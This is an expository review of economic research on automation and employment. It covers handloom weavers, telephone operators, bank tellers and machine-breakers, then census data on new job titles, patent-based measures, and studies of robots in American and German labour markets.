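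Many weavers stayed in the trade for decades at falling pay, partly by choice. The MIT Stone Center's *What can the early industrial revolution teach us about technology and work* cites evidence that weavers resisted better-paid factory jobs because the conditions were terrible and they would have lost control of their working day. They also had few other jobs to move to. In 1820 Britain had twice as many handloom weavers as factory workers, spinning had already been mechanized, and Lancashire, where many of the weavers lived, had no other booming industry. Power looms created repair jobs, but for far fewer people than the looms displaced. Factory employment took off only in the 1820s, when a weaver who had entered the trade in its best years, around 1800, would have been approaching middle age.

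### American cotton mills

In the United States, the power loom is the standard example of automation that created jobs. American mills adopted it in 1814, and employment in them grew for more than a century while machines took over more of the work. Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, traced employment in textiles, steel and car-making over two centuries and found that it rose and later fell in all three.

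According to Bessen (2019), a companion chapter in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, output per worker in cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, and Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. If production kept pace with consumption, the mills needed more than three times as much labour at the end of the century as at the start.

Bessen's explanation is that people put cloth to many uses and value some far more than others. They will buy a first set of clothes even at a high price, but curtains only once cloth is cheap. In 1814 most people could not afford most of the cloth they wanted, so each fall in price brought many new buyers and uses. By the mid-twentieth century people had nearly all the cloth they wanted, so the price elasticity of demand had fallen below one and further automation removed jobs. The part of the industry that weaves broad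 cloth from cotton and man-made fibres employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011.

Rising incomes would produce a similar pattern, since people who grow richer buy clothes first and other things later, but Bessen thinks falling prices mattered more. Between 1810 and 2011, American output per person rose about thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold and the price of cloth fell roughly a thousandfold after adjusting for inflation. Imports also eliminated some jobs, especially from the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

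The British and American histories of the power loom look contradictory mainly because they cover different people. Bessen counts production workers in the textile industry, so his figures leave out the unpaid work that mills replaced in American households, which had made much of their own cloth. A count of only factory weavers in Britain would show that the power loom created jobs there too.

His model also assumes that machines make each worker more productive, and it sets aside machines that replace the worker completely, which he considers rare. This seems fair for mill weavers. In an earlier paper, *More Machines or Better Machines?* (2008), Bessen found that labour-saving technical change accounted for nearly all the growth in weavers' productivity, and that much of the saving came from skills the weavers had learned. A handloom weaver's skills were of little use in such a mill, and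 many of the gains went to people who had learned the new machines from the start.

The long series does not track individual workers. From 1958 to 2011, employment in this part of the industry fell by an average of about 5.4% a year. If people work for forty years, retirement removes around 2.5% of a workforce each year. Some of the others who left would have quit anyway, but over half a century many mill workers must have lost jobs they wanted to keep.

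### Telephone operators

In 1920, women at switchboards still connected telephone calls in most American cities, joining the two lines by plugging a wire into a socket. Telephone operators made up about 2% of the American female workforce and about 4% of the nearly three million young, white, American-born women who worked. Most worked for AT&T, which ran most of the telephone network and was the country's largest employer.

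Dialling let callers make the connection themselves. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange until the line reached the right telephone. Inventors had built such a system by the 1890s, but AT&T began using it only in the late 1910s. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) discusses how the company took most of a century to automate fully. Dials served 32% of its telephones in 1930 and 60% in 1940, and the last manual exchange closed in 1978. In any one city, however, the change was abrupt. After two or three years of preparation, engineers cut the wires from the switchboards and connected the new equipment in a few minutes.

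This mixture of slow spread and sudden local change makes the case useful. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, searched AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages for the dates when cities switched to dialling. Their main sample has 2,846 cities that had populations of up to 100,000 in 1920. By 1940, 261 of them had switched. Lawrence, a mill town in Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, switched in March 1939.

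The method compares changes over time. Suppose, using invented figures, that between the censuses of 1920 and 1930 the share of young women with jobs rose by four percentage points in Lowell and by three in Lawrence. Whatever else was happening to young women in Massachusetts would have affected both towns, so the method attributes Lawrence's one-point shortfall to dialling. The study makes this comparison for all the cities at once, allowing for their size.

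The comparison fails if AT&T chose cities where jobs for women were already growing or shrinking. Feigenbaum and Gross find that the company mostly chose larger cities, because switchboards become harder to run as the number of possible connections grows. In the decade before a city's telephone service was automated, young women's employment there changed at much the same rate as in cities that were not about to automate. Feigenbaum and Gross's results also hold when they allow for how fast each city's industries were likely to grow.

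#### Young women who came later

After a city switched to automatic dialing, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell immediately by 50% to 80%. The city permanently lost about 2% of the jobs held by young women of this background. Up to 40% of operators left each year and new recruits took their places, so the loss closed an entry-level job to a much larger group, perhaps 10% to 15% of the women born around the turn of the century.

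Even so, the share of young women in work did not fall. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators dropped by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists, stenographers and secretaries rose by 0.5. Women in their early twenties more often went into office work, which paid about the same as operating a switchboard. Teenagers more often took restaurant jobs, which paid less.

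Some of the office jobs existed elsewhere but were new to the city. Feigenbaum and Gross found that the growth in secretarial work came mostly from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. For example, a doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients, and "medical stenographer" became a job title in these years. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that such employers may have already wanted these workers but had been competing for them with the telephone company.

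This is some of the best evidence for the reinstatement effect, partly because the productivity effect was so small. AT&T usually raised its charges when a city switched to dialling, and dialling saved the users of a business telephone less than an hour and a half a year. By Acemoglu and Restrepo's reasoning, a technology this mediocre should have been bad for workers unless employers found new work for them.

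The result is less certain than people who cite it tend to suggest. The best estimate is a rise of 0.03 percentage points in the share of all young women in work, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.8 to +0.9. The loss of operators' jobs amounted to 0.66 points on the same scale, so the interval includes the possibility that nothing replaced them, though the growth in specific other jobs makes this unlikely. The evidence on wages is weaker still. Feigenbaum and Gross see no clear fall, but they cannot rule out changes of 10% in either direction.

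Recovery also depended on the local economy. The switch to dialling did reduce young women's employment in the cities where the Great Depression was most severe at the start. It seems to have done the same in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, where most jobs went to men.

#### Women already at the switchboard

Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual operators from one census to the next to find out what happened to them. Most women changed their surname when they married, which makes them hard to trace, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had put on the website FamilySearch. They traced 27,473 operators over ten years. Where they could, they compared each one with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood, then compared the results between cities that had switched and cities that had not.

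Telephone operators in cities that switched to automatic exchanges were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators a decade later, so about a third fewer stayed in the job than otherwise would have. Those who were over 25 at the start of the decade were about 7 points less likely to have any job at the end of it. The women still working, some of whom had left town, were in occupations that paid about 5% less than those of comparable operators elsewhere. They were also about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

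In a government survey from the time, officials spoke to 78 displaced operators in two cities a year after the switch. The telephone company had taken back 18 of them, 33 had found work elsewhere, including ten in shops and eight in offices, and the other 27 had done neither. Many of the women had been unemployed for a while and then taken lower pay.

None of this is visible in the national totals. The telephone industry had 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, because the network was growing faster than AT&T could automate it. It still had 153,000 in 1940. But the share of operators who were 25 or younger fell from about two-thirds in 1920 to little more than a quarter in 1940. Machines had taken over the local calls, and as with the accounting clerks, automation left the harder part of the job to fewer people. The remaining long-distance and emergency calls required more experience,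 so by 1940 the occupation was mostly closed to young women looking for work.

### Bank tellers

Bank tellers are the most popular counterexample to fears of automation. Cash machines spread through the United States from the 1970s, and by 2010 there were around 400,000. The machines took over handing out cash, the task most closely associated with tellers. Yet the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010.

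Bessen gave the best-known explanation in his 2015 book *Learning by Doing*. Cash machines let banks run a branch with fewer people, so the average urban branch went from about 20 tellers in 1988 to about 13 in 2004. Because branches were cheaper to run, banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches grew by 43%. The remaining tellers spent less time counting money and more dealing with customers and selling them loans and credit cards.

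The mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain the rise in teller jobs. Urban branches went from an average of 20 tellers to 13 while their number grew by 43%, which leaves 7% fewer urban tellers. On these figures, the new branches offset most of the job losses but not all, so the national increase must have come from elsewhere or from other years. That increase was also small, and because total American employment grew by more than 40% between 1980 and 2010, tellers became a smaller share of the workforce.

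Cash machines may not have been the main reason banks opened the new branches. Until the 1980s and 1990s, many states limited how many branches a bank could open, and federal law restricted branching across state lines. Legislators removed most of these limits while cash machines were spreading. Banks would probably have opened many of the branches even without the machines. If so, the machines eliminated more jobs than the totals show, because jobs at branches opened after deregulation offset some of the losses.

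The number of tellers has since fallen steeply, from about 600,000 in 2008 to about 364,000 in 2022, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. One possible cause is the smartphone. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, but apps that deposit cheques and move money make branches less necessary. Other possible causes include bank mergers after the 2008 financial crisis, years of low interest rates that made deposits less profitable, and the declining use of cash. All of these happened across the country at about the same time, so economists cannot separate their effects by comparing places that changed at different dates, as they can for the telephone.

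Bessen's textile series suggests that customers may eventually have had all the bank branches they wanted, as they did with cloth. That would fit the numbers, but so would the spread of smartphones. The totals also don't show what happened to individual tellers. Many people do the job for only a few years, so banks could have cut many posts by not replacing those who left. Nobody would then have been dismissed, but school leavers would have found fewer teller jobs.

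### Breaking the machines

Workers objected to machines long before economists had statistics. Schneider notes that workers destroyed spinning machines in the 1770s, and that a 1780 booklet proposed taxing the machines because they took people's work. This may have been the first proposal to tax automation.

The most famous machine-breakers were the Luddites, who were active in England mainly between 1811 and 1816. In Nottinghamshire they were stocking-knitters who worked with frames of a kind two centuries old. They smashed the frames of employers who cut pay rates or made shoddy stockings cheaply, and often left others alone, so the modern use of their name to mean a blind hatred of technology fits them poorly. The croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy shears, were more directly threatened, since the machines they attacked did exactly their job. In 1812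 Parliament made breaking a frame punishable by death.

Researchers can best measure the unrest that came later, on farms. Labourers threshed grain by hand, using a flail to separate it from the husk, and this work supplied up to half of their winter income. The threshing machine dates from 1786 and spread faster after 1810. A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold and needed so little skill that farmers could run it with women and boys. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to break the machines, and the revolt spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting and machine-breaking. People called these the Swing riots, after the fictitious Captain Swing whose name appeared on threatening letters. The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

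The poor harvest, bad weather and recent revolution in France could have caused the riots, even though the rioters attacked threshing machines. To test whether the machines were also a cause, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned them, such as notices of farms for sale. They added machines listed in agricultural surveys and compared the machines' locations with records of the riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes with no known machine and in 26.1% of those with at least one.

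Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would make the link between machines and riots look weaker than it was, or some other feature of a parish may have led to both. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soil because heavy clay was hard to work. Parishes that were all clay had about half as many machines as parishes with no clay. They also had fewer riots in 1830, although soil type had made no visible difference to unrest before then.

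If soil affected riots only through the machines, each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots over the next two years. That figure can't be taken literally, since the simple comparison gives about 0.35. The gap probably exists because newspapers mentioned very few of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had ever appeared in the advertisements, so each recorded machine stands for many unrecorded ones. The assumption about soil is also open to question, which makes the doubling of the risk the safer figure. Wheat-growing parishes may have differed in other ways that mattered only in a bad year, and earlier riots were too rare to provide a strong test.

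Machines provoked much less unrest where labourers could find work elsewhere. In the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons, where labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these last results suggestive, since they could not use the soil test on the smaller groups. Still, the results fit the weavers' history well. The people who lost most from a machine, and had most reason to fear it, depended on one kind of work in a place that offered little else.

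### Which cases become famous

A good case history can show how machines, prices and new jobs affected one another, including the order of events, which a national total would hide. The telephone study can also estimate what would have happened without the machine, because Lowell kept its operators for fourteen years after Lawrence lost them. There is no such comparison for spinners or bank tellers, so their histories depend more on judgement about which of several changes harmed these workers.

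The lesson drawn from a case can also depend on the year in which the account ends. Textile mills looked like a success for workers in 1900 but a warning by 2011. In 2010 bank teller employment seemed to prove that automation creates jobs, but by 2022 the occupation had shrunk by more than a third.

The famous cases also don't represent automation in general. Schneider and Jane Humphries point out in their essay *Stranded spinsters* that people who discuss artificial intelligence usually cite handloom weavers, bank tellers and telephone operators, and overlook the hand spinners, a larger group who lost their work earlier. The spinners were women and children who worked at home with simple tools, and they left few of the records that economists like to use. Some historians also assumed that the women had stopped working because they preferred to. Omitting the spinners makes past automation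 look less harmful than it was, and Schneider thinks this helps explain why so many economists doubt that technology has ever caused lasting mass unemployment.

The spinners are not typical either, as Schneider acknowledges. Few occupations have employed so many people, and few machines have saved so much labour. Telephone operators are also unusual, because connecting calls was nearly their whole job and one company decided when to automate it. Most workers do a wider mixture of tasks, and most machines are adopted by thousands of separate firms at different times. Historians are unlikely to have studied a trade that lost one task in ten and carried on much as before. To estimate how often automation leads to each of these outcomes, researchers would need to start from a full list of occupations, including those that changed little.

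## Census records of jobs that did not exist before

The US Census Bureau keeps a record of new work in ordinary trades as well as famous ones. Its coders use an index of about 35,000 job titles to sort what people write about their jobs into several hundred official occupations. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, compared editions of this index from 1930 to 2018 to see which titles had appeared, in which occupations and why.

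### How a title enters the index

When coders repeatedly find a job title that fits nothing in the index, they tell their managers, who add it if it is distinct and common enough. The Bureau doesn't mark which titles are new, and it rewords old titles and drops gendered ones such as "key boy". Autor and colleagues therefore matched successive editions by computer, checked the results by hand and excluded titles that only renamed existing work. For example, they did not count "software applications developer" because "software developer" was already listed.

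Some of the retained job titles come from new technology, while others seem to come from changes in taste, income or the age of the population. Each title is dated by the edition that first lists it, so the 1950 titles entered during the 1940s.

| Edition | Probably from changes in taste, income or population | Probably from new technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Acrobatic dancer | Operator of automatic welding machines |
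| 1950 | Tattooer | Airplane designer |
| 1960 | Director of pageants | Textile chemist |
| 1970 | Mental-health counsellor | Computer application engineer |
| 1980 | Hypnotherapist | Controller of remotely piloted vehicles |
| 1990 | Conference planner | Designer of circuit layouts |
| 2000 | Amusement park worker | Artificial intelligence specialist |
| 2010 | Sommelier | Wind turbine technician |
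| 2018 | Drama therapist | Cybersecurity analyst |

A job title may enter the census index long after people begin doing the work. Orville and Wilbur Wright told the census they were bicycle merchants in 1900 and aeroplane inventors in 1910, but the index did not include "airplane designer" until 1950. It added "sommelier" in 2010, though waiters had recommended wine long before then. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that a new title often reflects a growing niche or a speciality within an old trade rather than a fundamentally new activity.

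Whether a new job title reflects a new task matters little to someone looking for a job, but it matters for the theory. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks offset automation because they give people work that nobody did before. If "fingernail technician" enters the index because more customers want manicures, the task itself may not be new. The index also leaves out new tasks within old jobs, such as the file clerks' move from keypunches to computers.

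### Three-fifths of employment, or rather less

Autor and colleagues estimate that roughly 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles added to the census index after 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

This is an estimate because the Bureau counts the workers in each occupation but not in each title. If an occupation has 200 titles and 10 of them are new, the method assumes that 5% of its workers hold the new ones. Autor and colleagues could check this for 1940, since the full census forms from that year are now public. Occupations with a larger share of new titles did have more people working in those titles, but the number rose less than in proportion to the share.

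In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor and the same three colleagues later counted workers in new jobs directly. They used confidential answers from the American Community Survey, a large yearly Census Bureau survey, and matched the job descriptions that some 18 million workers wrote between 2011 and 2023 to titles in the index. They found that 18.3% of workers held titles added since 1970, compared with about one in three under the older method.

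The gap exists partly because a new title takes years to attract workers, while the older method assumes that it gets its full share immediately. The direct count may also be a little low, because Autor and colleagues treated doubtful matches as old work. Even so, the three-fifths figure is probably too high. If the older method overstates the share for titles from 1940 to 1970 by the same proportion, the true share is nearer one-third, although the error may be smaller for those titles because they have had longer to attract workers. Researchers cannot check this directly for now, because the Bureau changed its occupation codes so much in the 1970s that they cannot match today's answers to titles added earlier.

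Even a perfect count of new work would not show how many jobs exist because of it, since someone who installs solar panels might otherwise have been an electrician. The index also can't be used to measure how much work has disappeared, because the Census Bureau rarely removes obsolete titles.

### New work before and after 1980

Between 1940 and 1980, new work was spread across occupations much as existing work was. Much of it was in factories and offices and paid middling wages. Bookkeepers, typists, secretaries, mechanics and foremen were among the occupations that grew quickly and gained many new job titles.

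After 1980, few new job titles appeared for typists, secretaries, machinists and bank tellers, and employment in these occupations declined. New work shifted to the two ends of the pay scale. Among college-educated workers, new professional jobs offset the entire decline in new middle-paid work. Among workers without a college education, low-paid health and personal services offset most of it. The MIT Stone Center notes that these service jobs tend to pay less and be less specialised than the earlier new work in production and offices.

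The total amount of new work is a poor guide to what a displaced worker could expect. A machinist who lost a job in 1960 could look for new kinds of work in other factories. By 1995, the growing occupations with many new job titles included software developers, registered nurses and hairdressers. The first two required years of study, and the third would often have meant a pay cut.

### Patents that add to an occupation and patents that replace it

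To find out where new job titles come from, Autor and colleagues distinguished augmentation innovations, which improve or extend what an occupation produces, from automation innovations, which do tasks that its workers do. They compared the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation. They counted a patent as augmentation if its wording was close to the occupation's job titles in the census index, which represent what the occupation produces. They counted it as automation if its wording was close to the occupation's task list in the Labor Department's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which represents what its workers do.

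The comparison uses software that places words with related meanings near one another, so a patent and a job description can match without sharing any words. Autor and colleagues kept the closest 15% of matches and gave more weight to patents that later inventors often cited. A 1999 patent on strengthening fingernails counts as augmentation for beauty workers, and a 1976 patent on automatic mail processing counts as automation for mail handlers. The same patent can count as both, such as a method for storing confidential information that augments the work of computer scientists and automates the work of billing clerks.

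Matching patents to jobs by similar wording is a rough test of automation. A 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat counts as automating laundry work, though the coat only reduces the need for a professional cleaner. The method also cannot show whether an employer ever used the invention.

Occupations with many automation patents usually have many augmentation patents too, so the results depend on occupations where the two counts diverge. Since 1980, machinists and cabinetmakers have faced much automation relative to augmentation, while industrial engineers have faced the reverse. An occupation with 10% more augmentation patents gained new titles about 2% faster over a decade. After accounting for augmentation, automation patents made no clear difference to new titles.

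#### The argument for cause

This pattern could arise even if inventions created no jobs. If customers want more of what an occupation produces, inventors will take an interest in it and employers will create specialities within it. Autor and colleagues therefore looked for inventions that were not prompted by such demand.

The analysis uses breakthrough patents, which differ from the patents of the previous five years but resemble those of the next ten. A burst of breakthroughs in a technology tends to precede a larger wave of ordinary patents about twenty years later, and patenting in these technologies was not unusually high before the burst. If nobody could foresee when the breakthroughs would come, some occupations were luckier than others twenty years later for reasons unrelated to the demand for their work.

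Autor and colleagues estimate that 10% more augmentation patents raise an occupation's employment by 0.36% over a decade, while 10% more automation patents lower it by 0.42%. These estimates use only the differences in patenting that earlier breakthroughs predict. With this method, they again find that augmentation, but not automation, leads to new job titles.

The argument fails if breakthroughs affect jobs in some way other than through the later patents. This seems quite possible for computing, which changed trade, management and consumer habits over the same twenty years. The estimates also compare occupations within the same industry, so they cannot show whether total employment rose or fell. If a new machine moves ten jobs from machinists to engineers, the comparison shows only a loss for the first group and a gain for the second.

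#### What customers want

New job titles also depend on demand, so a declining industry loses existing jobs and gains fewer new specialities. After 1990, occupations concentrated in industries that competed with Chinese imports gained fewer new titles than other occupations. They had not lagged in the 1970s and 1980s, which suggests that the imports were the cause.

Population changes that bring in customers have the opposite effect. Old people buy different things from young families, so Autor and colleagues used the changing age structure to predict spending on each industry. Occupations with faster predicted growth in demand gained new titles faster. This helps to explain the new titles among waiters, housekeepers and practical nurses, since few patents augment their work.

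#### A stronger drag since 1980

Autor and colleagues then estimated the effects on employment separately for each half of the period they studied. The table shows the change in an occupation's employment over a decade when it has 10% more patents of each kind.

| | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, simple comparison | +0.21% | +0.08% |
| Augmentation, using breakthroughs | +0.52% | +0.28% |
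| Automation, simple comparison | −0.03% | −0.20% |
| Automation, using breakthroughs | −0.28% | −0.51% |

Automation seems to have become more harmful to employment in the occupations it affects, and augmentation less helpful, but the evidence for a change is weaker than it looks in the table. For automation before 1980, the 95% confidence interval around the breakthrough estimate is roughly −0.9% to +0.3%, so the true effect could have been zero or larger than the later one. The simple comparison is more precise but does less to rule out other explanations.

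The two halves of the study also use different patents and different task lists, one from 1939 and one from 1977, so "10% more automation" may not mean the same thing in both. Autor and colleagues therefore warn against firm conclusions. In *The race between automation and new work*, a summary for general readers in Microeconomic Insights, they write only that the results tentatively suggest automation may be outpacing new work.

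### Displacement and reinstatement since 1947

Acemoglu and Restrepo reached a similar conclusion from national accounts, which record how much each industry produces and how much of its income goes to workers. They began with total wages per head of the American population and split the growth into four parts:

1. The productivity effect is the growth in output per head.
2. The composition effect comes from spending that moves between industries where workers get a large share of income and industries where they get a small one.
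3. The substitution effect is the change in labour's share within an industry that follows from changes in wages and the cost of capital, with each task still in the same hands.
4. The change in task content is whatever change in labour's share within industries is left over.

Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate the last part by subtraction. In an invented example, labour's share of an industry's income falls by 5% in five years, when changes in wages and the cost of capital should have lowered it by 1%. The remaining 4% counts as displacement. If labour's share rises by more than those changes can explain, the excess counts as reinstatement. The national figures are averages across all industries, weighted by size.

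| Average per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in total wages per head | +2.5% | +1.33% |
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% |

In the four decades after 1947, the displacement of labour by automation and its reinstatement through new tasks cancelled out almost exactly. In the next three decades, displacement was twice as large as reinstatement, and the difference reduced the demand for labour by about 10% in total. Displacement was strongest in manufacturing, at about 1.1% a year.

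Growth in total wages slowed by 1.17 percentage points a year. Slower productivity growth accounts for 0.86 points of that, and the worsening balance between displacement and reinstatement accounts for about 0.34. People who cite these figures as proof that automation has held back wages tend to leave out the productivity contribution. Acemoglu and Restrepo think the two are connected, since new tasks also raise productivity and mediocre automation raises it very little, but the decomposition cannot test that.

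These numbers are estimates rather than direct counts of the tasks that machines took over or people started. The method assumes that an industry does not both automate and create new tasks within the same few years. If automation removed 6% of labour's share and new tasks restored 2%, the method would record displacement of 4% and no reinstatement, so both effects may be larger than the table shows.

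Other changes can be mistaken for automation because they also lower labour's share of income. Moving labour-intensive tasks abroad has this effect, though Acemoglu and Restrepo find that it mostly affected different industries. A firm also keeps a larger share of its income, without buying any machines, if it gains the power to charge more or to pay workers less than they could earn in a competitive market. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge this and leave it for later work.

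They have some evidence that the leftover part measures roughly what they say it does. From 1987 to 2017 it was more negative in industries with more robots and routine jobs, and more positive in industries with many new job titles or worker-reported "emerging tasks". They also calculated that if no tasks had moved between workers and machines, productivity would have had to grow several times as fast as it did to explain the changes in labour's share. The direction of the shift after 1987 is therefore fairly credible. The exact sizes are less so, and they describe labour's share of income, which can fall through lower pay as well as fewer jobs.

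### Who gets the new work and what it pays

Autor and colleagues also used the direct count in their 2026 paper to find that new titles go disproportionately to young, educated and urban workers. Even within the same occupation, industry and county, people with advanced degrees are 2.9 percentage points more likely to hold a new title than otherwise similar people who stopped at high school, a large gap when the average is 18.3%. Workers aged 55 to 64 are the least likely to hold one, probably because younger people find it easier, or more worthwhile, to learn something new.

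People with new job titles earn about 17% more than other workers, mostly because many new titles are in well-paid occupations. Among similar people in the same occupation, industry and county, those with new titles earn 1.8% more. The difference is 3.9% for new titles linked to technology and 1.0% for other new titles.

The premium seems to fade as more people learn the work. In the 2011–2023 surveys, it was 4.8% for titles added since 2000, 1.6% for those from the 1980s and 1990s, and slightly negative for those from the 1970s. The same decline appears among titles linked to technology and among the others, which makes fading a more likely explanation than recent titles being better paid by nature. The premium is also some evidence that new titles are not just fashionable names for old jobs, since a new name alone should not raise anyone's pay. This evidence isn't conclusive, because employers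 may give the fashionable names to their best people.

None of this shows that displaced workers moved into new work. The closest evidence comes from 1.8 million people whom Autor and colleagues followed from the 1940 census to the 1950 census. Among people with old job titles in 1940, 7.2% had a new one in 1950, compared with 19.0% of those who already had a new title in 1940. Some of that 19.0% had moved to a still newer title. New work therefore went disproportionately to people with experience of it. The sample includes only people with jobs in both years, so it leaves out displaced workers who never found another job. It also contains relatively few women, who are harder to trace between censuses.

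The war plants of the 1940s are a more hopeful case. Autor and colleagues compared counties where the US government financed a large factory during the Second World War with similar counties that got none. Both groups had the same share of workers in new job titles in 1940, but by 1950 the share was 0.35 percentage points higher in counties with a plant. People who had lived and worked in those counties before the war were 0.4 percentage points more likely to end up in new work, against an average of 5.7%. So new work can reach local workers as well as newcomers. But the plants brought a surge in demand for labour, while workers displaced by a machine often look for jobs in places where demand has just fallen.

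### Counts of jobs that AI has created

The Census Bureau last updated its index in 2018, so the index contains no job titles that have appeared since ChatGPT's release. The available counts of those titles come mostly from companies with data on job advertisements or online profiles.

The most quoted figure comes from the networking site LinkedIn. In *AI has already added 1.3 million new jobs, according to LinkedIn data*, its chief operating officer, Shapero (2026), reports 1.3 million new AI-related roles worldwide in two years, plus more than 600,000 jobs in data centres. Shapero names AI engineers, data annotators (who label the examples that models learn from) and "forward-deployed engineers" (who adapt software at a customer's premises). Fortune (2026) quotes a stronger claim from the company's report, that AI is for now "creating more jobs than it is replacing".

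Shapero does not explain how LinkedIn arrived at 1.3 million or give a figure for the jobs replaced, so the article doesn't support the stronger claim. Many of the new AI engineers were presumably software engineers before. If a programmer changes employer and title but writes similar code, the count of new titles rises by one while employment stays the same. Census managers try to screen out such cases, and Autor and colleagues screened again, but Shapero mentions no such check.

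Even if all these AI jobs are new, they are "a small sliver of the labor market", according to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). The article's pay figures also fit the pattern of new work since 1980, with a wide gap between the top and the bottom. The median advertised salary is $223,000 for a "member of technical staff", a common title for researchers and engineers at AI companies, and $51,000 for a data annotator.

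Larger numbers usually measure something other than new occupations. According to PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), American job advertisements that ask for AI skills rose by 66% in 2025, to more than a million, or 2.8% of all advertisements. An advertisement for an accountant who can use AI counts towards this total, even though accountancy is an old occupation and the employer may be replacing someone who left.

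## Statistical studies of robots and computers, and of the workers they displaced

Economists estimate a technology's net effect on jobs by comparing heavy adopters with light ones, because a count of new job titles leaves out the jobs that machines removed. This method suits industrial robots well because the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, surveys suppliers every year and records how many robots each industry uses in each country.

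The federation counts a machine as a robot if it works without an operator and can switch between manual tasks such as welding, painting and packing. A loom or a lift does not count because it does only one thing. Robots are a fairly pure case of automation because a welding robot mostly does what a welder did, whereas a computer may take over a clerk's work or help an engineer do more.

### Robots in American towns

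In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 American commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. The number of robots in the United States quadrupled between 1993 and 2007, an increase of about one robot for every thousand workers.

Nobody recorded how many robots each area had, so Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted the number from the area's industries. In an invented example, a fifth of a town's workers make car parts, the car industry installs ten robots per thousand workers, and the town's other industries install none. The town's predicted exposure is then two robots per thousand workers.

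A simple comparison could mislead if struggling American industries bought robots to cut costs, since they might have cut jobs even without the robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the number of robots that the same industries installed in five European countries, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. European purchases are more likely to reflect improvements in robots than the troubles of any American industry.

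"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of an area's people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77%, relative to areas with no new robots. In a town of 100,000 people, about 60,000 of them workers, 60 more robots would mean 390 fewer jobs, or about 6.5 jobs per robot.

This is more than the robots could have replaced directly, because Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that a robot does the work of about three people. Most of the other losses were in construction, shops and personal services, whose customers had less to spend. In one version of the estimate, manufacturing accounts for only 0.16 points of a 0.45-point fall in employment. A barber in a car town can therefore lose work because of robots, even though the barber's own exposure to them is zero.

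About three-quarters of the additional people without jobs had stopped looking for work, so the unemployment rate did not include them. Claims for retirement and disability benefits also rose in the exposed areas.

Robots probably caused these losses. Between 1970 and 1990, before most of the robots arrived, employment and wages changed at similar rates in areas that later got many robots and areas that got few. The results also hold after accounting for Chinese imports, which reduced local employment about two and a half times as much as robots did. The main weakness is that the car industry explains two-thirds of the differences in exposure to robots, so anything else that harmed car towns in those years could look like an effect of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked this by separating the car industry's robots from all others, and found similar effects for both.

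The comparison also misses any benefit that every area shares. If robots make cars cheaper, people in towns without robots gain too. Acemoglu and Restrepo used an economic model to include such gains, and estimated that each extra robot per thousand workers lowered national employment by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. That is 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 jobs in total. The national estimates depend on assumptions, such as robots cutting the cost of a task by 30%, and they advise more caution with these than with the local estimates.

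### German factories and German services

Germany has far more robots for its size than the United States. In 1994 it already had almost two for every thousand workers, more than twice the European average, according to a column by the German researchers published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute. If each robot had the same effect in Germany as in the United States, job losses should have been severe.

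Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied the American method to 402 German local labour markets between 1994 and 2014. The average area gained about 4.6 robots per thousand workers, and the most exposed areas were those with large car plants, such as Wolfsburg and Ingolstadt. They found almost no effect on total employment. With all their controls, they estimated that one more robot per thousand workers raised it by 0.07% (95% confidence interval roughly −0.3% to +0.4%).

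The equivalent American loss is about 1% of local employment, so the German figures rule out an effect of that size per robot, but not a smaller one. At the average German exposure of 4.6 robots, the interval runs from a loss of about 1.3% of jobs to a gain of 1.9%.

The small total combines two larger, offsetting changes. *Adjusting to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier presentation of the research, estimated a loss of two manufacturing jobs per robot, matched by growth in services. Much of that growth was in services that local businesses buy.

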